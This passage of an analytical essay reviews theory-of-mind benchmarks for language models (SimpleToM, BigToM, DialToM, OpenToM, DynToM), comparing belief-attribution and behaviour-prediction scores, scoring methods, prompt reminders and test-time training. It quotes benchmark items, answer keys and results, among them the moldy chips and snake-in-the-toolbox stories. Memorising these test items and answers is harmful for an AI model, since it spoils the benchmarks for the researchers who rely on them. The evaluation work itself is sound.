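Perhaps models misunderstand the judgment question. Gu and colleagues tried several versions of it on the same three models, and no score exceeded 30%. Some versions changed the answer options. One replaced "not reasonable" with a criticism written for the story, such as "irresponsible", and another offered "implausible", "reasonable" and "irresponsible". Others changed the question to whether the character's choice was wrong, whether it was reasonable, or which of the two it was.

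The version that asks whether the choice was wrong is the most useful, because its correct answer is "No", so a model that preferred negative answers would do very well on it. The three models did not, so a preference for negative answers does not explain their results. It could still explain those of GPT-oss-20B, which was not one of the three.

However, all four rewordings of the question, like the standard version, state that the character took the unaware action "and not" the aware one. In Mary's case, this means that she paid for the chips and did not "report the moldy chips". A reader could easily take this to mean that Mary had considered reporting them, in which case she must have known about the mold. Three of the four rewordings strengthen this impression by saying that the character "chose" one action over the other. A version that mentioned only what Mary did would have been a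 better test.

People seem to understand the wording, since the crowdworkers who answered 50 of these questions were highly accurate, but models may be more sensitive to it. Gu and colleagues give only a 30% ceiling, not the score for each version, and they report no comparable rewordings of the behaviour question.

They also varied the rest of the prompt by telling GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer as one of five characters, including a lawyer, a clinical psychologist and a factory worker who distrusts the COVID-19 vaccine. The gap remained large with all five. Judgments made as the lawyer were somewhat better than the others, but still scored far below chance.

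### How the scoring method can change a result

Two of the models that Gu and colleagues tested also appear in Saxena and colleagues' paper, with very different scores.

| Model and source | Attribution | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Gu and colleagues | 88.1 | 38.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Saxena and colleagues | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Gu and colleagues | 76.4 | 25.3 | 23.4 |
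| Qwen-2.5-7B, Saxena and colleagues | 83.4 | 50.7 | 74.0 |

With behaviour and judgment combined, Qwen's gap shrinks from about 52 points to 21, while Llama's grows. Qwen also goes from being slightly worse at judgment than at prediction to being much better at it.

Gu and colleagues read off the letter that the model writes, "(A)" or "(B)". Saxena and colleagues compare the probabilities of the options themselves, adding up the logarithms for all the tokens in each option:

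score of an option = log p(first token) + log p(second token) + …

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so long options are at a disadvantage. Suppose one option has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has eight with a probability of 0.6 each. The short option gets a total probability of about 0.063 and the long one about 0.017, even though the model assigns a higher probability to each token of the long one. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens would remove this bias, but Saxena and colleagues use the plain sum.

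Answer length may distort the behaviour scores, because the two actions can differ a good deal in length. It is a poor explanation for Llama's low judgment score, because a bias toward shorter answers would favour "Reasonable", the correct answer, over "Not reasonable". A preference for particular words is more plausible. If a model tends to choose "Not reasonable" because the phrase fits more naturally after the question, it will be wrong almost every time, since the correct answer is always "Reasonable". A preference for "Reasonable" would make it right almost every time.

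By contrast, a model that favoured one letter would score near 50% if the right answer is (A) as often as (B). Both occur as right answers in the examples that Gu and colleagues print. A letter preference could therefore explain why Llama-3.1-8B scores near chance in one paper and is consistently wrong in the other.

Besides their scoring methods, the two studies differ in prompt layout, and Gu and colleagues used a hosted "Turbo" version of Llama. Without a test that changes one thing at a time, we can't say how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

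Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compare probabilities, but they correct for another source of error. The tokens that spell "box" can also begin "boxes", so their probability may be too high for the word itself. The corrected probability counts only the complete word. SimpleToM's options are mostly phrases rather than single words, so this correction would probably matter less there than one for length.

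### Are the questions answerable?

If many of the stories were faulty, no respondent could score highly on them. Gu and colleagues therefore searched for the prompt that gave the best results. The best prompt shows the model its own answer to the attribution question and tells it to think step by step, paying attention to what each person is aware of. With this prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 96.9% of the behaviour questions and 96.5% of the judgment questions right. Its average over all three kinds of question was 97.1%, and GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B both averaged over 94%.

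With the best prompt, Claude disagreed with the judgment key in only about 40 of the 1,147 stories. Gu and colleagues treat this as a check on the quality of the set. Unless the prompt hides many faulty stories, such stories can explain only a small part of GPT-5's roughly 688 misjudgments.

But the prompt could hide some flawed stories, because it strongly encourages a model to assume that the character is unaware, and on SimpleToM that assumption always matches the answer key. If a story had a problem that the character would obviously notice, Claude could still agree with the key for the wrong reason. The high score is better evidence that the unaware action makes sense for someone who is unaware. We still rely on the judgment of the three annotators who passed each story for whether its character really would be unaware.

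Even so, at least one printed item is debatable. William has an infected spider bite on his stomach, and a coworker who can't see it invites him to a beach volleyball tournament. The coworker then expects him "to enthusiastically accept", which the answer key counts as reasonable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that expecting enthusiasm without considering why someone might decline is unreasonable, whatever one knows about the bite. This is a fair objection to a badly chosen "action" and has little to do with theory of mind. When shown its own statement that the coworker was unaware of the bite, Claude gave the expected answer.

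### Which part of the gap survives

The judgment failures of the large 2024 models are the hardest results to attribute to the test. They are far too frequent to come from guessing or faulty stories, they persisted when the question was reworded, and a habit of assuming ignorance would have prevented them. The main remaining possibility is that the phrase "and not" caused them. The evidence for the behaviour gap is weaker, because the gap shrinks considerably when the prompt mentions awareness. For models with only a few billion parameters, the results don't reliably show how large the gap is or whether the behaviour or judgment score is higher.

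The weakest part of the usual description is the claim that models know what the characters believe. Whatever the reason, models do give incompatible answers about the same character. But a correct "not aware" is weak evidence of knowledge in a test where no character is ever aware. Pairing each story with a version in which the character's belief is true would help to settle this. If a model correctly said that Mary was aware of the mould when she had seen it and unaware when she hadn't, its high attribution score would reflect knowledge of her beliefs, and the gap would be real. If it called her unaware in both versions, its attribution accuracy would fall to 50%, and most of the gap would be a failure to track beliefs rather than to use them.

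## Does the gap appear on other tests?

The gap appears on some other tests but not all. On one that uses real counselling and persuasion dialogues, most strong models do even worse at prediction than they do on SimpleToM. The gap seems smaller on an older set of stories that resembles SimpleToM, and on two further tests it is mostly small and sometimes reversed. The tests define applied questions differently, so part of the difference in results comes from the tests rather than the models.

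### BigToM, and one model on two sets of stories

Asking about belief and action in the same story predates SimpleToM. BigToM, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023, uses causal templates to produce stories in which something changes and the character either notices or doesn't. Its two-option questions ask what the character believes or will do. Thinking for Doing, which Zhou and colleagues introduced the same year, turns belief questions into a choice of whom to help. To choose well, a respondent has to work out which character lacks a piece of information, without being asked directly.

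Newer models have replaced the ones these two teams tested, but BigToM is still in use. Chung and colleagues ran it on the same twelve models as SimpleToM. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them across all question types.

| Model | BigToM | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| Jev-1.13 | 89.2 | 59.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 86.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna (2026) | 85.1 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 84.5 | 67.0 |
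| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 65.3 |

The BigToM column mixes belief and action questions, but we can still use it to work out the largest possible gap. GPT-5.6-Luna got 14.9% of the questions wrong, and the gap would be largest if all of those errors were on action questions. If a third of the questions are about actions, the model would then have answered about 55% of them correctly and all of the belief questions, a gap of 45 points. If half are about actions, the gap would be 30 points. Both are smaller than the model's 56-point gap on SimpleToM. The actual gap on BigToM is probably much smaller than 56 points, since some of the errors are likely to be on belief questions.

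Chung and colleagues gave Jev, one of the models that answer with probabilities instead of text, 200 behaviour questions from each test, so its scores can be compared directly. It got 92.0% right on BigToM and 65.0% on SimpleToM. BigToM is easier partly because it includes characters who noticed the change, and a respondent who ignores what the character believes still gets those questions right. But that can't explain the whole difference. If half of the 200 BigToM questions involve a false belief, Jev got 84% of that half right even if all its errors were there.

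A more likely reason is that BigToM's stories make explicit whether the character noticed the change, while SimpleToM leaves the reader to infer this. The explicit statement partly serves as a reminder, because it puts the character's ignorance into the prompt before the model predicts anything. In a further experiment that fits this explanation, Chung and colleagues put the attribution question about the same story before the behaviour question, in some runs without an answer and in others with Jev's own answer or the opposite one.

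| What Jev saw before the behaviour question | BigToM | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.0 | 65.0 |
| The attribution question, unanswered | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| The question with Jev's own answer | 97.5 | 88.5 |
| The question with the opposite answer | 97.0 | 75.5 |

On SimpleToM, just mentioning awareness produced about two thirds of the improvement. Jev's own answer added another 8 points. But Jev made exactly the same predictions when Chung and colleagues replaced its answers with "No" for every story, so the gain isn't evidence that Jev had worked out what each character knew. On BigToM, even the opposite answer barely hurt predictions, presumably because the story itself makes clear what the character noticed.

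Chung and colleagues also group questions from all nine of their tests by topic. One group covers applying mental states to behaviour. Jev does relatively badly on both this group and the beliefs group, but three of the other four models of its kind do better on application than on any other group. These rankings suggest that application questions are not inherently harder, but they don't measure the gap, because the groups draw on different tests.

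### DialToM, which supplies the mental state

SimpleToM and BigToM both use invented stories, whereas *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses excerpts from conversations between real people. These come from counselling sessions about habits such as smoking, online chats in which a helper supports someone in distress, and exchanges in which one person tries to persuade another to give money to a charity. Each excerpt is about 200 words long, and the questions are always about the client, the person seeking support or the potential donor.

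The test has two kinds of question, each with four options. Retrospective questions are attribution questions. The model reads the excerpt and answers a question about one of six states: what the person believes, wants, intends, feels or knows, or how far they trust the other speaker. For a prospective question, the model gets a list of all six states without the excerpt and must choose which of four short stretches of dialogue comes next.

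For example, a client in one counselling session wants to fit in with friends and believes that alcohol is hard to avoid in social situations. Several of the options deal with peer pressure. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, picked one of these as the best match. In it, the counsellor suggests that the client may drink for fear of being disliked, and the client confirms that alcohol is hard to avoid in company.

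The prospective question is an applied one, but unlike SimpleToM's behaviour question, its prompt supplies the mental state. A wrong answer therefore can't come from a failure to infer that state. The list also includes an intention, in a sentence that begins "I will", which ought to make prediction easier.

Yadav and colleagues tested 14 models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eight of them in counselling (C), emotional support (S) and persuasion (P). The last column is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of question.

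| Model | State, C | State, S | State, P | Next turns, C | Next turns, S | Next turns, P | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.7 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 83.1 | 80.5 | 87.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 38.2 | 29.1 | 19.6 | 66 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 17.7 | 29.1 | 17.9 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 93.5 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 14.7 | 16.3 | 16.9 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 5.9 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 84 |
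| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 10.3 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.5 | 84.8 | 87.9 | 18.4 | 19.7 | 7.1 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 27.1 | 34.5 | 6.6 | 16.8 | 10.3 | 19 |

Eight of the 14 models average more than 90% on the state questions. All of these except Gemini 3 Pro have a gap of at least 65 points.

Yadav and colleagues also report an effect size, Cramér's V, for each model in each kind of dialogue. Here it measures how strongly the type of question determines whether the answer is right, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). DeepSeek-V3 has the highest values, from 0.87 to 0.90, and Gemini 3 Pro has values between 0.24 and 0.33. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest value, 0.11 on emotional support, but only because it does badly on both kinds of question.

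### Why most models score below chance on DialToM

Blind guessing would get 25% of the prospective questions right, and most of the models score lower than that. So they aren't simply lost without the dialogue. With four options, a guess is wrong three times out of four, and the reasoning used earlier for two options gives:

share of questions with a systematic error ≥ 1 − 4 × accuracy

GPT-4.1 got 5.9% of the counselling questions right, so something must have drawn it to a wrong option in at least 76% of them. For GPT-5, the minimum is about 41%.

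The way Yadav and colleagues made the options may explain part of this. To produce the wrong continuations, they gave GPT-4o the excerpt, the correct continuation and a wrong mental state, and asked for a different conversation that would follow from that state. The correct continuation was apparently what the speakers really said next. If so, the wrong options were written to express a mental state, while the right one is ordinary talk, in which people often don't say what they think. A model that favors the clearest expression of a mental state could easily choose GPT-4o's versions. Testers could check this by showing models the four options without any list of states. If a model chose the same wrong options as before, the list would have had little to do with its errors.

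Two further results are consistent with this suspicion. Yadav and colleagues gave three models the full dialogue as well as the states, on a sample of 100 questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 27.9% to 65.0%, but GPT-5 reached only 22.5% and Mistral 24B, a smaller open model, 15.8%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 and Mistral lack the necessary reasoning ability. But these models may also have failed to pick the next lines of the conversation because they were responding to something in the options.

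The other result comes from an easier version of the test, which replaced GPT-4o's wrong continuations with unrelated pieces of dialogue. GPT-5's accuracy in counselling rose from 14.7% to 94.9%, slightly above its score on the state questions. Yadav and colleagues reasonably take the rise as proof that the original version prevents models from answering by topic alone. But the rise also shows that the size of the gap depends on the wrong options, since GPT-5's gap in counselling was 79 points in the original version and slightly below zero in the easier one. SimpleToM is less open to this problem because its wrong action is what the character would sensibly do if they knew the key information.

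People found the prospective questions hard too. Yadav and colleagues had 22 paid verifiers check a sample of 1,000 and kept the 523 on which the verifiers agreed well enough. Only 136 of the 400 counselling questions passed. The verifiers had much more trouble recognising the correct continuation than rejecting the wrong ones. The scores in the table use only the questions that passed. This filter removes the most doubtful questions, but it can't remove a difference in style that runs through the whole set.

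The best evidence that the questions are answerable comes from two experts who tried 20 of the counselling questions without seeing the dialogue. A professional counsellor got all 20 right, and a co-author of the paper with experience of such dialogues got 16, as did Gemini 3 Pro. With only 20 questions, the counsellor's true accuracy could be as low as 83%, still far above that of most of the models. So a reader with the right skill can infer the continuation from the states, which most models fail to do.

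There is no usable comparison with ordinary people. Yadav and colleagues didn't give lay participants the prospective questions, and the three who answered the state questions scored between 24% and 32%, close to chance. When they were wrong, they nearly always chose the same wrong option. Yadav and colleagues see this as a sign that the wrong options were well made, but the same pattern would appear if someone had scored the answers against the wrong key. I would not read much into this baseline, and it doesn't show that models understand these speakers better than people do.

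### What sets Gemini 3 Pro apart

Gemini 3 Pro's result shows that a language model can do well on this task. Yadav and colleagues asked all models to output only a letter, but let reasoning models reason internally first. Reasoning before answering doesn't by itself explain Gemini 3 Pro's success. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also reasoning models but did far worse, so the content of the reasoning must matter.

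To compare the models' reasoning, Yadav and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 grade 50 pairs of reasoning texts from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, without telling it which model had written which. Gemini's texts averaged 6.0 out of 8 and GPT-5's averaged 3.9. The largest differences were in whether the text checked the chosen option against the rest of the listed states, and whether it argued from those states rather than from similarity of topic. GPT-5 didn't discuss the mental states at all in five of its 50 texts, and it tended to stop at the first option with the right theme. That tendency is a plausible explanation for the gap, since several options share the right theme and only one fits all six states. But the grader also had the correct answers. It was told to disregard whether the models had answered correctly, but it may still have favoured the one that was usually right.

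A second experiment gave the reasoning texts to weaker models as a guide. On the counselling questions, Gemini's texts raised Mistral 24B from 5.9% to 60.0% and the even smaller Mistral Nemo from 6.6% to 49.0%. GPT-5's texts raised them only to 7.0% and 12.0%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that Gemini has a method that other models can follow. They had masked phrases such as "Option A" to avoid giving the answer away, but the texts still describe what happens in the option that Gemini prefers. A weaker model could match that description to an option and copy Gemini's choice without following the argument. The results look much like copying, since Gemini is right 83% of the time and GPT-5 only 15%.

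Yadav and colleagues also tested whether Gemini had memorised the dialogues. They replaced the listed states with contradictory ones, so that no continuation fitted, and added the option "None of the above". Gemini 3 Pro chose this option in 80% to 95% of cases, which is evidence against memorisation. Mistral 24B chose it in 97% to 99%, even though it almost never found the right continuation in the main test. Mistral rarely chose "None of the above" when one of the continuations did fit, so it wasn't just choosing that option by default. It seems to notice when nothing fits the states but can't tell a continuation that fits from one that nearly does, which is a less serious failing than ignoring the states.

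No other model in the study comes close to Gemini 3 Pro. Google withdrew the preview version in March 2026, so nobody can repeat the test with it, but Yadav and colleagues have kept its answers for others to check.

### OpenToM and DynToM ask for something else

Saxena and colleagues calculated the gap on two more tests, OpenToM and DynToM, for the three models they had tested on SimpleToM. Neither test divides its questions into attribution and applied questions, so they sorted the existing question types into those two groups.

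| Test and model | Attribution | Applied | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenToM, Qwen-2.5-7B | 46.5 | 38.0 | 8.5 |
| OpenToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.1 | 40.9 | 5.2 |
| OpenToM, GPT-oss-20B | 35.1 | 35.9 | −0.8 |
| DynToM, Qwen-2.5-7B | 30.5 | 37.8 | −7.3 |
| DynToM, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6 | 15.9 | 13.7 |
| DynToM, GPT-oss-20B | 16.6 | 11.7 | 4.9 |

These gaps are far smaller than the 21 to 72 points that the same models show on SimpleToM, but the questions don't support the conclusion that the gap is peculiar to SimpleToM.

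In one OpenToM story, Amir likes scarves and Diego doesn't. Amir watches Diego move a scarf from a basket to a donation bin. Saxena and colleagues count a question about Amir's attitude to what Diego did as attribution, and a question about how full the basket is now, from Amir's perspective, as applied. But the second question is also attribution by the definition used here, because it is about what Amir believes. Answering it takes several steps, since a reader must work out that Amir saw the move and that a basket with one scarf fewer is less full, but none of them involves predicting what Amir will do. The attitude question is arguably closer to applied theory of mind, because a reader has to use Amir's liking for scarves to work out his reaction. The OpenToM gap is therefore between a question about a feeling and a question about a belief that takes more steps to answer.

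The numbers of options differ as well. The attitude question has three, so guessing gets 33% of such questions right. OpenToM's questions have between three and six options, and Saxena and colleagues put the chance level for the whole set at about 25%. One way to allow for this is to ask how far a score has moved from chance towards perfection:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100 − chance)

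Correcting for chance, at 33.3% for the attitude questions and 25% for the others, shrinks Qwen's gap from 8.5 points to about 2. Llama's gap becomes a 2-point lead for the applied questions, and GPT-oss-20B's becomes a 12-point lead. The correction is rough because the chance level for the multi-step questions is probably somewhat below 25%, but a lower level would favour the applied questions even more. A reasonable change in the calculation is therefore enough to nearly eliminate or reverse the OpenToM gap.

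DynToM follows two characters through five scenes. In one example, Henry, who works at a hotel, suspects some guests, learns that they were only on a scavenger hunt, and later catches a colleague manipulating the inventory. Saxena and colleagues count questions about a single scene, such as what Henry believes in the first one, as attribution. They count questions about how states relate to each other or change over time, such as how his belief changes over the five scenes, as applied. But the question about change is also about Henry's beliefs, and some single-scene questions are about what a character does, not a mental state. The division separates one moment from a longer development and has little to do with the difference between stating a belief and using it.

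Most of the DynToM scores are also too low to interpret. The questions have seven or eight options, so random guessing scores 12.5% to 14.3%. GPT-oss-20B is close to that on both kinds of question, and Llama is close to it on the applied ones. Only Qwen is clearly above chance on both, and it is the model whose gap is reversed. Recognising a description of how a state develops across scenes may be easier for it than picking out a state in one scene.

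OpenToM and DynToM provide almost no evidence about whether models use beliefs to predict behavior. BigToM and DialToM provide some, and together they suggest that the gap isn't confined to SimpleToM but depends heavily on how much help the story gives and how plausible the wrong options are. None of the four tests includes questions about whether it was reasonable for a character to act on a false belief, so they don't show whether SimpleToM's largest gap, the one in judging behavior, would appear on other tests.

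### Acting on a belief instead of predicting from it

Some papers use similar terms for a different question, which is whether models themselves act well on beliefs they can report. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to predict what others will do "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. By that definition, SimpleToM's behaviour questions and DialToM's prospective questions are both literal, although Yadav and colleagues call the latter functional. Riemer and colleagues had older open models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. The models predicted 92% to 97% of the moves correctly, but most of them played little better than at random. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts several agents in a simulated house, each with private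 information and limited means of sending messages. On the hard tasks, seven models answered an average of 45.0% of questions about each other's knowledge correctly, but none of them completed any task in all three attempts. The 45.0% is an average over single attempts, which is a more lenient standard. By that standard, GPT-5.4 completed 3.3% of the hard tasks and answered 44.2% of the belief questions correctly. However, Juneja and colleagues generated the hard tasks mainly from examples that current models had failed. On the standard tasks, two Gemini models did better at the tasks than at the belief questions, and one of them scored 39.2% on the tasks and 27.5% on the questions.

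## Do models lack the link from belief to action, or fail to use it?

Large models can usually use a person's belief to predict the right action once the prompt draws attention to that belief. Smaller models also improve, but they still predict the wrong action in many stories where the prompt contains the correct belief. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that give a model one kind of help and measure how much its predictions improve.

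### Missing capacity and unused competence

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations of the gap. Models may lack some of the reasoning ability needed to turn a belief into a reliable prediction, or they may have the relevant social knowledge but not apply it consistently in their ordinary answers. Better prompts may be enough to fix the second problem, but developers would need to improve the models to fix the first.

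The difference is easier to see if we split prediction into two steps, as Zhu, Zhang and Wang do in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). A reader infers what the character believes from what the character has perceived, and then works out the action from that belief and the character's desires. In symbols:

P(action) = Σ P(belief | what the character perceived) × P(action | belief, desires)

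The sum runs over the possible beliefs. Mary either knows about the mould or doesn't. Suppose a model assigns a 98% probability to her being unaware, and a probability of paying of 95% if she is unaware and 5% if she is aware. Its overall probability that she will pay should then be 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 93%.

An attribution question tests only the 98%. If the model lacks the capacity to link belief to action, its probabilities for the actions are wrong, and it would expect Mary to report the mould even if it assumed she didn't know about it. Telling it what she believes would then help very little. If the model has this capacity but doesn't use it, its probabilities are all sound, but it answers from the facts of the story instead of combining them. Telling it what Mary believes should then help a great deal.

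### Showing a model its own answer

Gu and colleagues used a mental-state reminder to give models the belief. They asked the attribution question, then copied it and the model's own answer into the prompt above the behaviour question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column is attribution accuracy minus behaviour accuracy with the reminder.

| Model | Attribution | Behaviour | Behaviour with reminder | Remaining gap, in points |
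|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.1 | 38.5 | 59.8 | 28.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 87.2 | 23.6 | 61.1 | 26.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 12.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 8.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 90.1 | 6.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.3 | 64.4 | 93.5 | 4.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 1.0 |

If a model always drew the right conclusion from the belief in its reminder, it would score the same on behaviour as on attribution, because its prediction would be right exactly when the attributed belief was right. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two scores are within a point of each other. The gap between the scores shrinks by nearly three quarters for GPT-4o and nearly four fifths for Llama-3.1-405B. These models can evidently predict the right action when reminded of the belief, which counts against the idea that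 they lack the capacity to do so.

The smaller models look different, because something also seems to be missing in their step from belief to action. The remaining gap is the minimum share of stories in which the reminder was right and the prediction wrong, and for Llama-3.1-8B it is 28%. In those stories, the model had just read its own statement that the character was probably unaware of the problem, but still predicted what someone aware of it would do. About two thirds of GPT-3.5's reminders wrongly called the character aware. But even if all its correct predictions came from stories with a correct reminder, it would have been right in only a third of those stories.

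The reminder does more than supply a belief, however. It also brings up awareness as a topic, and it does so just before the model chooses. In Chung and colleagues' experiment with Jev, even a reminder with the opposite of Jev's own answer improved its predictions on SimpleToM. So part of the gain for other models may also come from the mention of awareness, and not from their own answer. (The reminder helps less, and much less evenly, with judgment questions.)

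### Room to think, and a hint about what to think about

A model that answers with a single letter has little opportunity to work through two steps, so perhaps it only needs to reason before answering. Gu and colleagues tested this by asking three models to "think step by step" before answering, a generic chain-of-thought prompt. A second version added the sentence "Think carefully about what each person is aware or not aware of." They also tried a system prompt that told the model to consider the mental state of everyone involved, without mentioning awareness.

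| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 49.5 | 58.2 | 67.0 |
| System prompt about mental states | 47.3 | 64.5 | 68.9 |
| Step by step | 62.8 | 57.2 | 77.2 |
| Step by step, with the awareness sentence | 87.4 | 87.5 | 92.7 |
| Reminder | 82.8 | 89.5 | 96.9 |
| Reminder and awareness sentence, step by step | 93.5 | 94.9 | 96.9 |

Room to reason doesn't help much on its own, adding 10 to 13 points for GPT-4o and Claude and none for Llama. The added sentence raises scores by another 15 to 30 points, although it contains no information about the story. The model still has to work out who is aware of what and then use the result, so this gain is better evidence of unused competence than the gain from the reminder, which gives the model the result.

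The system prompt about mental states barely helps, perhaps because "mental state" covers moods, wishes and intentions as well as knowledge. A model could consider the neighbour's fear of snakes and still get the wrong answer. The awareness sentence directs the model to the one aspect of the character's mind that matters in every SimpleToM story. The model therefore doesn't have to recognise without help that the character may not know something, as a person facing a new situation would.

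The two hypotheses are hard to separate when a model can infer a belief and derive an action from it, but may not notice that the question calls for either. If a tester can fix the answer by adding a sentence that reminds the model to do so, the model seems to have an ability it didn't use, but for a user who doesn't know what to add, the model in effect lacks that ability.

The reasoning model o1-preview did fairly well without the awareness sentence. It averaged 536 output tokens per behaviour question, while the three models in the table used about 230 to 300 with the sentence. Gu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may have let o1-preview check its reasoning and backtrack. But reasoning before answering can't fully explain this result, because o1 and GPT-5 also do it and predicted behaviour much less well.

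### The snake in the toolbox

A model can reason step by step without ever taking the character's point of view, as one of GPT-4o's reasoning texts shows. In the story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that contains a venomous snake. The question is whether the neighbour will keep a safe distance and alert animal control, or offer to help her carry it. GPT-4o chose animal control without chain of thought, and reached the same answer with the generic prompt.

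The text begins correctly. It states that the toolbox contains a snake, which only the reader knows, and that the neighbour sees Emily carrying the toolbox. But it then predicts that the neighbour will be concerned about safety given that "the toolbox contains a dangerous snake". This uses the snake to explain the neighbour's reaction, although nothing in the story connects the two.

After that, the text describes the neighbour as "knowing or suspecting" that there is a snake, without explaining how the neighbour could know or suspect this. It also argues against the offer of help because carrying the toolbox would put the neighbour at risk, and for animal control because professionals can handle the snake safely. These are good reasons for what the neighbour ought to do given all the facts, but they are irrelevant to what a neighbour who sees only a heavy toolbox will do.

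When the prompt included the awareness sentence, GPT-4o started from the same two facts but added that the neighbour was not aware of the snake. Going through the options again, it reasoned that calling animal control would make sense if the neighbour knew about the snake, and that offering to help makes sense for someone who sees a person with a heavy load. It chose the offer of help. It also answered correctly when asked directly whether the neighbour was aware of the snake.

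So the model could produce every part of a correct answer, but the generic prompt didn't elicit the part about awareness. The example fits unused competence well, but Gu and colleagues picked it as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common this error is. A reasoning text can also be a poor record of how a model reached its answer. GPT-4o chose animal control even when it wrote no reasoning, so the text may largely be a justification of that choice.

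### Training on one answered question

Saxena and colleagues tried to recover the missing predictions by changing the model itself for a moment. Their method, which they call belief-state test-time training, adjusts a model separately for each test question. For a behaviour question such as Mary's, it works as follows:

1. Choose another story about the same kind of situation, together with its behaviour question and correct answer. This is the support question. It might be about a shopper who pays for milk that went bad in storage.
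2. Attach an adapter to the model. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, here in the top quarter of the model's layers. The original weights stay fixed, and the adapter has no effect at the start.
3. Adjust the adapter in three small steps, so that the model becomes more likely to choose the correct answer to the support question.
4. Use the adjusted model to score the two options for Mary.
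5. Return the adapter to its starting values before the next test question.

The adjustments in step 3 reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired output. With two options, Saxena and colleagues' answer loss is:

answer loss = −log [ p(correct option) ÷ (p(correct option) + p(wrong option)) ]

If the model gives "pay for the milk" a probability of 0.01 and "report the bad milk" 0.02, the fraction is one third and the loss is about 1.1. The loss falls towards zero as the correct option becomes more probable relative to the wrong one.

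Any improvement might come merely from exposure to a similar story. To check this, Saxena and colleagues repeated the procedure with a plain text loss, which trains the model to predict each next token of the support story and doesn't involve the answer:

plain text loss = average of −log p(next token | the text before it)

The paper reports this comparison only as an average across all three kinds of SimpleToM question. Plain text training changed that average by less than a point in all three models. Training on the answer did 1.8 to 2.5 points better than plain text training, so the small gain comes from the answer.

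The reported percentages below are for behaviour questions alone. In the condition with an answered example, the model reads the support question and its answer in the prompt, and its weights stay the same.

| Condition | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 50.7 | 28.9 | 69.6 |
| Test-time training | 55.0 | 37.1 | 71.4 |
| Answered example in the prompt | 60.5 | 66.0 | 73.4 |
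| Reminder | 62.0 | 63.2 | 74.8 |
| Reminder and test-time training | 66.4 | 69.7 | 77.3 |

A model can get most of what it needs to improve from the prompt. Combining the reminder with training raises Llama-3.1-8B's score by nearly 41 points, but the reminder alone accounts for 34 of them. Adding training to the reminder gains 6.5 points for Llama, 4.4 for Qwen and 2.5 for GPT-oss-20B. Llama also does far better when the same support question is in the prompt (66.0%) than when the model is trained on it (37.1%).

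Saxena and colleagues also tried a step-by-step instruction, which raised or lowered scores by at most about 4 points. This result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because they compared the probabilities of the options immediately after the prompt, so the models apparently wrote no reasoning.

The Llama results agree well with those of Gu and colleagues. The two studies' scores for the 8B model differ by almost 10 points without help, but with the reminder they are 59.8% and 63.2%. In both studies, this model often predicts the wrong action even when its prompt includes the correct belief. In Saxena and colleagues' version, it did so in at least 36% of stories, and GPT-oss-20B, which got every attribution question right, did so in at least 25%. Saxena and colleagues' scoring method favours short options, which may explain some of these errors, but it can't explain Llama's errors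 in Gu and colleagues' study, where the model wrote down its choice.

### When correct mental states hardly help

Another experiment seems to point to a missing capacity. DynToM, the test that follows two characters through five scenes, has questions about how their mental states change over time. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table listing the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. If the models' only problem was working out these states, their scores should have risen sharply.

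Giving the models the correct table raised their scores very little, from 35.7% to 42.2% for Qwen, from 19.7% to 22.0% for Llama and from 13.0% to 14.5% for GPT-oss-20B. With tables they had filled in themselves, the models scored almost as well, at 38.4%, 20.8% and 14.3% respectively.

These averages slightly understate the table's effect because they cover all the questions, while the paper describes the table only as an aid for questions about change. Judging from the other published scores, a little over a quarter of the questions are about a single scene. If the answers to those stayed the same, the table raised accuracy on questions about change from 38% to roughly 47% for Qwen, from 16% to 19% for Llama and from 12% to 14% for GPT-oss-20B. These scores are still low for models that were given the relevant states.

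But the models may have had trouble with the table rather than with the mental states. When Llama instead read up to four answered questions about the same scenes, its accuracy on questions about change rose from 15.9% to 26.8%. A few states given as questions and answers helped it more than the complete table did.

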